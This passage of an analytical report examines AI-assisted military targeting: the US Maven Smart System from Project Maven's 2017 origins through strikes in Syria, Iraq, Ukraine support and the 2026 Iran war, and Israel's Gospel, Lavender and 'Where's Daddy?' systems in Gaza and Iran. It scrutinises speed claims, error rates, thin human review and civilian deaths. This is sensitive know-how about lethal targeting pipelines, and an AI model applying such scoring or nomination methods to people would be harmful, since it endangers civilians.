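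In the demonstration, a person picks the target and the software handles the paperwork, but in the Post's account of Iran, Maven made the first suggestion. Both may be right, because an operator can start from a suggestion or from the map. Central Command's spokesperson was more guarded, telling Manson that AI tools help generate "points of interest". American staff had used nearly the same phrase when they passed coordinates to Ukraine, for anything just short of the legal definition of a target. The phrase implies that people decide whether a point of interest becomes a target.

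Nominating a target with three clicks takes very little effort, which makes the system attractive but also dangerous. If easier nomination leads to more nominations and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has more cards to check. The card for a doubtful detection may also look much like the card for a certain one. Albergotti reports concern that human reviewers may not keep up, or may approve strikes without enough time to look for civilians.

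Once a target is added to the board, Maven compares it with the available forces and produces a ranked list of ways to strike it. The top match in the demonstration was a unit called STRYKER1, which could reach the target in 4 minutes 23 seconds. The operator can change which criteria the ranking favours. Flecto lists the criteria on the screen as missile match, time to target, fuel and munitions. None of these covers harm to civilians near the target, so that has to be considered elsewhere in the decision.

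The list can be wrong if the inventory is wrong, for example if an aircraft has already fired a missile that Maven still lists as on board. The ranking criteria can also be poor. If an operator ranks by time alone, the fastest option comes first, even if a slower aircraft has a smaller bomb that would spare the house next door. There is little evidence that officers relied on these rankings in Iran. Manson told Mosley that language models in Maven can help pair weapons with targets, but she was describing the system in general.

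The file goes up to a commander for approval. Chatham House cites a 2024 Pentagon release which said that Maven assists chain-of-command approval for strikes. A former senior defence official told the Post that legal advisers review a nominated target and that a three-star commander usually approves it, or someone higher if it is sensitive. Manson says Claude can help with "everything short of sign-off". When she studied Maven in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in their decision cycle where people took part, and computers were replacing people at three of them. There is no comparable public count for Iran.

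The software could shorten this step further. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that Palantir representatives, who were not talking about Iran, described trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and the system connected the sensor to the weapon. The weakness of any such arrangement is that software can record that a commander pressed "approve" but not whether the commander had read the file. Palantir's head of UK and European operations told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop" and added, "That's the current setup," according to Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*.

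After the strike, Maven takes in new images of the site and helps staff judge the damage. Defense One (2026) lists damage assessment as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and matching munitions to them, and notes that this function is older than any language model. In the demonstration, the target was more than 95 per cent destroyed and there was no collateral damage. Real assessments are less clear-cut, because a photograph can show a collapsed roof but not who was under it. The assessment also measures whether the strike destroyed the building in the file, so a strike on a school wrongly listed as a factory can still count as a complete success.

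### One screen in place of "eight or nine systems"

Before Maven, Stanley said, staff spent hours moving detections from one system to another by hand. According to CSIS, analysts might consult several disconnected systems and printouts from terminals in different places. Staff could also mistype a coordinate each time they transferred data.

Stanley said the "real issue" in Maven's early years was workflow, not AI, which makes it harder to credit AI with the later improvement. His team had good computer vision models, but during an army exercise it found an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. Finding objects faster didn't help much when people still had to carry the results from one place to another.

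Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its first years, made a similar point in March, saying that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are surely approximate, but if they were exact, software that did all the gathering would make the job about 33 times faster without improving the analysis. Much of that gathering is ordinary data integration. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Manson's book, gives AI more credit, attributing a tenfold gain in targeting speed to computer vision and a further fivefold gain to language models. CSIS repeats these figures but doesn't say how they were measured.

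Object detection and the single screen are hard to separate in practice. Detection picks out objects in video that nobody would have time to watch, and the screen shows the results to the people planning strikes, who otherwise wouldn't be using the system that stored them. The coverage claim for Iran is therefore stronger if "AI" means the whole platform than if it means only the parts that learn from data.

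A single system also means that a wrong record reaches everyone at once and looks the same to all of them. When the work was spread across eight or nine systems, several people handled the same information, and any of them might have noticed a problem. But the old way also produced dangerous errors. Manson describes an American team in Afghanistan in 2001 whose targeting device ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had reset to the team's own coordinates, and the missile hit them. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but offers no figures from combat to support this.

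Maven was not the only such system in the war. The Washington Institute says that Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril, also integrated sensor data, and Cooper spoke of "a variety" of tools. "Most of the kill chain on one platform" is a fair description of what Maven can do, but it is unknown how many of the 13,000 targets went through it from start to finish.

### Warnings to aircrews

The most specific claim about speed in Iran is about getting threat intelligence to aircrews, not choosing targets. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that an AI tool had cut the time this takes from 20–30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, so under the old process a warning could easily have arrived too late.

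According to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026), a small team built the tool on the first day of the war, when it realised that Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk. Getting intelligence to aircraft crews was slow largely because it was Top Secret, and people had to convert it to the lower Secret level before they could send it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. Nine crew members used AI "bots" to do the conversion. Conley said that the team had put humans "on the loop", which usually means that people supervise a process and can step in, but don't approve each item.

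His claim is more precise than Cooper's, since it names a task and gives a time before and after. But it covers only delivery. Someone still had to detect the Iranian threat, which may have taken much longer than three seconds. Air Force Times does not connect the tool with Maven, so its report supports the idea that AI was useful in the campaign, but not that one platform ran it.

Conley also said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but Air Force Times doesn't report how many. By its count, Iranian fire had brought down two crewed American aircraft over Iran, and Iran had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reapers. Nobody outside his command can say how many more aircraft Iran would have hit without the warnings, so these losses don't refute his claim.

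## American use of AI in targeting from 2017 to January 2026

Project Maven was almost nine years old when American officers used the Maven Smart System against Iran, and American forces had already used its software in at least five other countries. Most of what the public knows about those years comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Later articles often repeat Manson's findings, so sources that agree may all depend on her interviews, many of which were with people who built the system.

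### Drone video in Somalia and the Middle East

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, approved Project Maven in April 2017 after seeing a demonstration of a model that a start-up had trained on unclassified drone video for $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Maven's stated purpose was to help analysts who could not keep up with the footage. Manson told Bateman about one case in which five people watched a screen all day and still missed a lot.

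Officials presented Maven as an intelligence tool, but Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Drew Cukor, its first chief, and his backers intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects. If she is right, the military's use of Maven in Iran was close to the original plan.

The team first sent the software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". The algorithm processed each frame of video separately, so a box around a truck could appear, vanish and reappear several times a second. It also marked far too many things, and the operators soon disconnected it. They tried again after a specialist joined them, and during a live raid the algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

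Reports of the early software's accuracy vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts it at about 80 per cent a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, while Kraus writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true of the same software. Suppose a drone films 100 trucks, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the trucks, but 56 per cent of its marks are wrong. The error rate matters more to an analyst who has to check every mark.

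When the software worked, it was fast. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran the same video through Maven, it detected the man in under a second, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. But the team already knew the video showed a shepherd, and the test didn't measure how many false alarms the software would have raised in ordinary use.

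In 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and began to analyse text, photographs and security camera footage too. Many potential users remained reluctant to use it. In Afghanistan the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. At this stage it mostly just detected objects, and users usually saw the results in the program they already used to watch drone video.

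### From Google to Palantir

Google supplied some of Maven's algorithms. Its employees protested when they found out in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor had hoped that Google would also build a map on which officers could see the detections and act on them. After Google's decision, he took that idea to Palantir, which developed a pilot over about six months in competition with others. The pilot became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's main job was to build the map, although accounts of Maven often say that it took over the project from Google.

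The military kept using Google's algorithms after the protest. They supported operations in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended in 2019. Another firm then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that firm and ended the arrangement.

### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019, a Maven detection led directly to a deadly strike in the Syrian village of Barisha. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle.

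*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, combines two sources for this account. The first is Manson's book, which made Maven's part public in 2026. The second is a survivor named Barakat, who told NPR in 2019 that he and two friends were in the vehicle on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

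The software correctly detected a vehicle, as it was built to do, but it could not distinguish fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi from labourers with coffee and pumpkin seeds. People had to judge who was inside during the raid, so a correct detection could still lead to a mistaken strike on a vehicle they might otherwise not have noticed.

Barisha supports the continuity view. It is strong evidence that AI was finding targets for American forces six years before the Iran war, though it involved only one vehicle. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the military also used Maven in the operation that killed the Iranian general Qassem Suleimani in January 2020, but does not describe Maven's role. The number of strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria in those years is classified. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

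### Twenty people and two thousand

In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether Maven could help with targeting directly. At its base in North Carolina that year, a rocket destroyed a tank that an AI program had located and identified. This was a first for American soldiers, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). It may have been a first only for an army exercise, because Bloomberg published the article two years before Manson's book revealed Maven's part at Barisha.

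The claim that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000 comes from the corps' exercises, called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practise the kill chain from finding a target to firing on it, beginning with simple simulations and finishing with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco (2024) studied the exercises in *Building the Tech Coalition*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise.

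Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Probasco doesn't say how performance was measured, and she gives no number of targets per hour or per day for either cell.

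The comparison may also be lopsided. "Benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included people who supported the 2003 cell from outside it, but the 20 do not include the engineers who built and adjusted the software, some of whom sat beside the soldiers during exercises. At least 21 companies took part in the work.

The claim that a team of 20 could match the 2003 cell has become stronger as people have repeated it. Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the cell, and that army leaders hoped one day to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth later said that the small team had exceeded the 2003 cell and that Maven could already make 1,000 decisions an hour. Whitworth then ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over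 much of Maven. A 2026 summary from CSET says that the same work had "required" a team of 2,000 in 2003, which is stronger than Probasco's wording. Ynet later described the team of 20 as part of the Iran operation.

If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be plenty of time to dismiss a rock that the software had marked as a truck, but it is very little time to decide whether to attack a building.

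An exercise is good evidence about speed and workflow. It can show that a satellite image reaches an artillery unit, that a request for approval gets to the right officer, and that 20 people can handle the workload. It also exposes faults. Soldiers in the corps noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it. On other occasions, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

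The organisers of an exercise know where the practice targets are, and no civilians live near them. A real enemy uses decoys, jams signals and parks launchers in towns, which makes identification slower and less certain. Twenty people who can process a list of practice targets might need far more help, or make far more mistakes, in a war.

### Points of interest for Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the same corps had to use Maven in a real war. Some of its members went to Europe and helped set up a targeting cell to support Ukraine. Developers had trained Maven's computer vision on images of the Middle East, and it worked poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. They collected new images and retrained the software, sometimes overnight. They eventually cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

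By May the corps was regularly sending Ukrainian forces "points of interest". Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. That record is not far below the average of about 340 targets a day that American forces struck in Iran, but it counts locations shared rather than targets struck. Ukraine decided whether to fire, and it is unclear how many of the locations it attacked. Manson told the radio programme Fresh Air in March 2026 that in one case Ukrainian forces hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it.

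This makes Ukraine a closer precedent for Iran than the United States' non-combatant status suggests. American staff did much of the work that comes before a decision to fire, on the same platform and against a large conventional army. In Somalia, the software had only marked objects on a video screen.

Long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Models that were right 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle.

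### The strikes of February 2024

US Central Command, which later ran the Iran campaign, used Maven in its strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2–3 February 2024. The strikes followed a drone attack that killed three US military personnel at an American base in Jordan. Later that month the command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. Airwars describes this as the US military's first public statement that AI had supported particular strikes.

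Manson told Fresh Air that, as far as she knew, this was Central Command's first large-scale use of Maven. Special operations forces had used it before, but piecemeal. She said that it helped narrow down "some of the 85 targets".

At about the same time, Maven located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, OODA Loop reports, again quoting Bloomberg. The United States was fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. It is unclear how many American strikes on the Houthis began with one of these detections.

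In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The military still had reason to use Maven, because it could go through far more images than the analysts.

The February strikes also killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi who was studying construction. He was standing a few metres from a parked car when an American weapon hit it, his brother told Airwars. In late 2024 the US military judged it "more likely than not" that the strikes had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. In a review released in summer 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. His family received a letter of condolence but says it got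 no compensation. Airwars and The Independent believe this was the first time the US military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. The military had rejected Barakat's claim about Barisha.

It is not certain that the strike on the car was AI-assisted. A military spokesperson first told the two organisations that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The first statement is therefore very weak evidence against the use of AI, because the military would have no indication of it if nobody had kept a record. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

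Maven's supporters say staff can trace every piece of data in it to its source. If so, someone should have been able to check whether a Maven detection had led to the strike on the car. The spokesperson's answer also matters for comparisons between wars, because if the military cannot say which of about 85 strikes on one night relied on AI, outsiders are unlikely to be able to count how many of the strikes on the 13,000 targets in Iran did.

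### The raid on Maduro

The January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is the most recent precedent and the one with the least evidence. Kraus writes only that Maven's software "reportedly" supported it. Neither he nor Shkurti Özdemir, who cites the raid as a precedent, explains what the software did. The press focused mostly on the reported use of Claude.

The Venezuela raid, which aimed to seize one man, was more like the al-Baghdadi raid than an air campaign against thousands of targets. Maven may have been used in much the same way in both raids, to spot people and vehicles that analysts had missed, but this is a guess. Its role in the al-Baghdadi raid stayed secret for more than six years, so the lack of detail about Venezuela doesn't mean its role there was small.

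The February 2024 strikes are a better precedent for the continuity view than Venezuela, so the view does not depend on Venezuela. The strikes involved the same command and the same system as the 2026 war, and an official described the use of AI on the record.

### From 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Maven had most of the functions that officials and reporters described during the Iran war. Probasco's account from that year includes the combined sensor data, object detection, shared map, approval route and damage assessments. The main later addition was the language model.

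An intelligence official told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. If these figures are right, the first day's strikes on Iran, which hit just over 1,000 targets, probably needed little more than the capacity Maven had before it included a language model.

Maven's user base grew much more than its list of functions. Whitworth said in 2025 that the number of users had more than quadrupled since the 2024 strikes. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands the following month. Both announcements came months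 after the April ceasefire, so they don't show how many people were using Maven when the war began. Not every user chooses targets. Whitworth said his agency wanted to use AI "for everything, not just targeting".

Growth in data is harder to confirm because the latest public count of Central Command's feeds, 179, is from 2024. The variety of data has clearly increased since 2017, but much of that increase came before 2024.

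When Probasco wrote, the army corps' version of Maven had no guaranteed long-term funding. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir from $480 million to $1.3 billion. In March 2026, during the war, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become an established programme with its own funding by the end of September.

None of this gave the software formal authority to order a strike, but commanders had far more targets to approve. There were over 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, compared with about 85 on that night in February 2024.

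## Israel's AI target selection from Gaza to Tehran

Israel, which attacked Iran alongside the United States, had its own targeting software. Most of what outsiders know about that software comes from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Journalists have described three systems used in that war: the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack; Lavender, which scores people by how closely they resemble known militants; and "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a wanted person comes home.

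The first detailed account was *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023 by +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. It drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) followed in April with testimony from six officers, all anonymous. +972 had shared these officers' accounts with The Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The Guardian's report, *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), is often cited as a second source on Lavender, but it agrees with +972's report partly because both rely on the same six people.

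### The Gospel

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Israel's air force, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in the 2014 Gaza war and ten days in the 2021 war. In 2019 the military set up a Targets Administrative Division to produce targets faster with the help of AI. The division's best-known tool is the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew.

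Nobody outside the military knows exactly what data the Gospel uses. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), an NPR report carried by OPB, describes a chain of programs. The earlier ones collect and classify intelligence, probably including phone messages, satellite images and drone footage, and the Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst. The target might be a rocket launcher, a command post or the home of a suspected Hamas member. The file for a home gives the number of civilians likely to die, according to five of +972's sources. If the standing order was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

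The military says that an analyst reviews the recommendation and decides whether to pass it on. A former officer told +972 that someone looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another said that staff worked from a checklist and felt judged by how many targets they produced. The accounts agree that a person was involved, but the officers make the check sound much weaker than the military does.

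The usual figure for the Gospel's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military. He said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine" produced 100 a day, which would be about 730 times as fast. But the machine he described was the whole division, which has hundreds of officers and soldiers, and it was working in wartime. A lecturer interviewed by NPR gave a lower estimate of 200 targets in 10 to 12 days for the Gospel, compared with 50 to 100 in 300 days for a team of 20 officers. On those figures, the Gospel was still roughly 50 to 120 times as fast.

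The military advertised the Gospel in November 2023, saying that it produced targets quickly and allowed precise strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants", but gave no accuracy figure to support this. OPB also reports that, after the 2021 war, an American think tank found that the military had kept records of the targets analysts accepted but had thrown away records of those they rejected. A model trained only on accepted targets has few examples from which to learn what a harmless building looks like. A vice-president of the think tank hoped that the military had since fixed this.

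The software also doesn't determine how strong a building's link to Hamas must be for it to become a target. One former intelligence official told +972 that Hamas had something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise a target could.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI removed a real limit on the bombing. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. That answer supports Ben Daniel's argument, but it is partly undercut by Netanyahu's reply that he did not care about targets and that the army should bring down buildings. He, at least, was willing to go ahead without a longer list.

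### Lavender

Lavender looks for people who resemble known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which characteristics known members shared from information the military gave it, then searched for those characteristics in the rest of the population, according to +972's report, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with a lawyer and a computer scientist who wrote a paper on Lavender, lists likely inputs that include phone locations, video surveillance, payments, records of who contacts whom, and family relationships. Everyone in Gaza receives a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold set by officers becomes a potential target.

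A man's score could rise if he changes his phone or address several times in a few months, or if he belongs to a chat group with a known militant. But a civilian whose home has been bombed may also change phones and addresses often, and in a crowded territory many people are in a chat group with a militant, perhaps a cousin or neighbour. The score measures resemblance to militants, which can be weak evidence of membership.

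Woodcock and Rehak say that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers have a list of confirmed militants and a much larger group of people whose status they do not know. They have no list of confirmed civilians. The method can work well, but it depends heavily on the quality of the first list. Fortune reports that the training data included civil defence workers, who are rescuers rather than fighters. If developers label these workers as militants, the software will tend to give high scores to other people who live and communicate like them.

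Abraham reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Guardian reports that it had done so "at one stage", so the figure is the size of a list that changed over time, not a count of people attacked. The officers said that in the first weeks the army let them adopt Lavender's list without checking the intelligence behind it. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

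The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. The Conversation quotes the military describing Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and Wood and colleagues report that Israel has likened it to a glorified Excel sheet. The military also says its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

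The word "database" resolves little, because a database can hold scores that another program has calculated. The main dispute is over whether the independent check was required in the early weeks. The officers say their superiors waived it, and the military says it was mandatory. Dated orders and records of how long officers spent on each file could resolve this, but outsiders don't have them.

Since September 2026 the dispute has also covered a documentary whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers for the film. The directors had already used some of these interviews in their earlier reports, so the 24 cannot all be counted as new witnesses alongside the six officers of 2024. The IDF first responded that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or even whether they had served. In a longer rebuttal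 on 1 October, it called them junior intelligence personnel with uncorroborated accounts, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). The second objection undermines the first, because the IDF could not know that the witnesses were junior without knowing that they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the rebuttal also denied that the military had let AI select targets.

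### Ten per cent, ten seconds and 3,700 people

Abraham reports a 10 per cent error rate for Lavender in Gaza and a review time of about 20 seconds per target. Shkurti Özdemir applies the 10 per cent to the Gospel instead and writes that operators often have just ten seconds for each target. +972's report on the Gospel gives no error rate, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and state power, also applies the 10 per cent to Lavender. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of how long he usually spent on each target during the first weeks in Gaza, and it does not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran.

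If 10 per cent of 37,000 flags were wrong, Lavender misidentified 3,700 people. But the 10 per cent is an estimate. According to Abraham, it came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved wide use of the list. If the sample was 400 names chosen at random, the true rate could easily lie between 7 and 13 per cent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people.

The calculation also assumes that the threshold stayed the same. If officers needed more targets and lowered it from 90 points to 80, the share of mistakes among the added names would probably be higher. An error rate measured before the change would then be too low for the longer list.

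The meaning of "wrong" is a larger problem. The checkers presumably compared the names with other Israeli intelligence about the same people. If that intelligence listed a rescue worker employed by the Hamas government as a Hamas operative, his name would count as correct. Some of the other 33,300 people could then be civilians under the laws of war. Not everyone on the list was killed, or even attacked, so the 3,700 figure is best understood as a rough estimate of mistaken labels. It excludes relatives and neighbours killed in the strikes, including strikes on people Lavender had labelled correctly.

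### "Where's Daddy?"

After officers approved a person as a target, "Where's Daddy?" tracked him and signalled when he entered his family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as a phone-tracking tool. It may involve very little AI, since a program can use an ordinary rule to compare a phone's location with a saved address.

The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to attack people at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. The military told The Guardian that it rejected any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and that it weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It didn't say in that statement whether the alerts existed. No one has published how many alerts the system sent or how many led to strikes.

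A phone's location doesn't reliably show where its owner is. The owner may have lent the phone to someone else, and a position worked out from phone masts can cover several buildings. One source told +972 Magazine that forces sometimes bombed on the basis of a wide phone location to save time. Even a correct alert goes out of date if the target leaves before the bomb arrives. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target was not there. Amnesty International found that this happened on 10 October 2023, when an attack on an apartment building killed 40 people. A Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. Nothing links that attack to "Where's Daddy?", but a check just before the bombing could have shown that he was out.

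### The June 2025 war

Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025 is a closer precedent for 2026 than Gaza because Israel was attacking the same country. An Israeli intelligence officer who had helped choose which people and sites to attack told the Associated Press that staff used the latest AI to sift quickly through the data they had collected. The officer said this work began in October 2024, about eight months before the attack. This is direct testimony that AI helped Israel select targets in Iran, but the officer described a tool for searching data during months of preparation and did not identify it as the Gospel or Lavender.

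The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Israel had located a secret meeting of senior Iranian officials during the war by hacking their bodyguards' phones. The officials themselves had stopped carrying phones. Like "Where's Daddy?", this method uses a device to infer a person's location. It is unclear how much of the analysis AI did.

Ynet also cites foreign technology sites as saying that groups linked to Israel used AI to cripple Iran's banking system in that war. That would be sabotage by hacking, not the selection of bombing targets.

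### The strike on Khamenei

The killing of Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 is the best-known example of Israel's use of AI in the war, though the public evidence that AI was involved is second-hand. Ynet summarises a Financial Times report that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and sent the footage to servers in Tel Aviv. Israel reportedly used algorithms to track the bodyguards who arrived at the house where Khamenei died, and to analyse their duty schedules and routes to work.

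AI is well suited to this because it can search a whole city's footage for the same car on different days. If a guard's car usually appears on one street an hour before an official arrives, analysts can begin to predict the official's movements. The footage would still show only the guards, so someone had to judge that Khamenei himself was in the house. Ynet does not explain the basis for that judgement. The analysis also depended on espionage, because the footage came from hacked cameras.

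Shkurti Özdemir writes that identifying and striking Khamenei took approximately 60 seconds. She gives no source, and the number can't describe the whole operation. Learning the guards' routines must have taken weeks at least, and a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour would need about an hour and three-quarters to cover the roughly 1,600 kilometres from Israel to Tehran. Sixty seconds might be the interval in which the bombs landed, or the time that some last check took. Until someone explains what the figure measures, it isn't evidence of how fast AI made the decision.

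### Which systems reached Iran

Ynet reported in the first days of the 2026 war that Israel was using the Gospel and Lavender in Iran "according to foreign reports". Israeli journalists often use this phrase for security matters that military censorship prevents them from reporting themselves. The phrase can cover reliable information, but Ynet's details are doubtful, because someone seems to have added Iranian examples to old reporting on Gaza. Ynet cites +972's investigation for the claim that the Gospel recommends sites such as nuclear facilities and Revolutionary Guard headquarters, but that investigation was about Gaza, and its examples were homes, high-rises and Hamas positions. Ynet also cites it for AI's part in the killing of Khamenei, which happened more than two years after +972 published its report on the Gospel.

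Shkurti Özdemir names all three systems in her account of the Iran war, again without a source. Neither she nor Ynet cites an official who confirms that Israel used any of them there, so their use in that war remains an assumption. That assumption is fairly safe for the Gospel, because a military that spent years building a division to produce targets would have little reason to leave it idle during a bigger air campaign.

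There is better evidence for Server in the Sky, a less famous system that detects and classifies targets in a drone's video. Haaretz reported in 2026, from internal military documents, that Israel had fitted its Hermes drones with this software. Israel used these drones heavily in Gaza, and drones with the same capabilities later flew over Iran. Ynet reports that Bina, a new AI division of the Israeli military, took part in a campaign for the first time in 2026. Bina combined most of the military's existing AI units, so some of the people who had worked on Gaza probably worked on Iran too.

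### From an enclave to a distant state

Gaza was an unusually easy place to collect data. Woodcock and Rehak attribute the range of Lavender's inputs to Israel's control of the territory, which is small and borders Israel. Israel does not control Iran's phone networks, population records or banks, so it has to break into each of them. The hacked cameras could have replaced some of this data in Tehran, but not in towns where Israel had not hacked any.

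Lavender would also make far more mistakes in a country as large as Iran. If it scored all of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people and wrongly flagged 3,700, it was wrong about one person in 600. The same rate among Iran's roughly 90 million people would produce about 150,000 false flags. The United States and Israel together counted about 17,000 targets in the main phase of the 2026 war, so a list like that would have been useless without much more checking. The model would probably also need retraining, because a pattern of phone use that is suspicious in Gaza may be normal in Isfahan.

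But Israel had less need for such a list in Iran. Lavender is meant to identify members of a secret armed group, whereas Iran's generals hold public posts and appear on television in uniform, so the difficulty is knowing where they will be. Many important sites, such as air bases and missile factories, are visible from space and have been on Israeli maps for years. Of the three functions, tracking a known person to a known building applies most naturally to Iran, and it is the one that the reports about bodyguards describe in both Iran wars.

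Israel had to track targets differently in Iran because they were farther away. In Gaza, aircraft were minutes away, so an alert that a man had come home could be enough for a strike. In Iran, he might have left again by the time a jet arrived from Israel. Once Israel had weakened Iran's air defences, it could keep armed drones or aircraft overhead, but for the first strike of a war, planners had to know in advance where someone would be. That may be why the software analysed schedules and routes to predict a meeting. Staff have hours or days to check a prediction of this kind.

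Lebanon may have been a step between Gaza and Tehran. According to the introduction to Woodcock and Rehak's interview, Lavender also searched for targets in Lebanon, most of which Israel did not control. If so, the system could work with less complete data than it had in Gaza, though Israel had still watched neighbouring Lebanon closely for decades.

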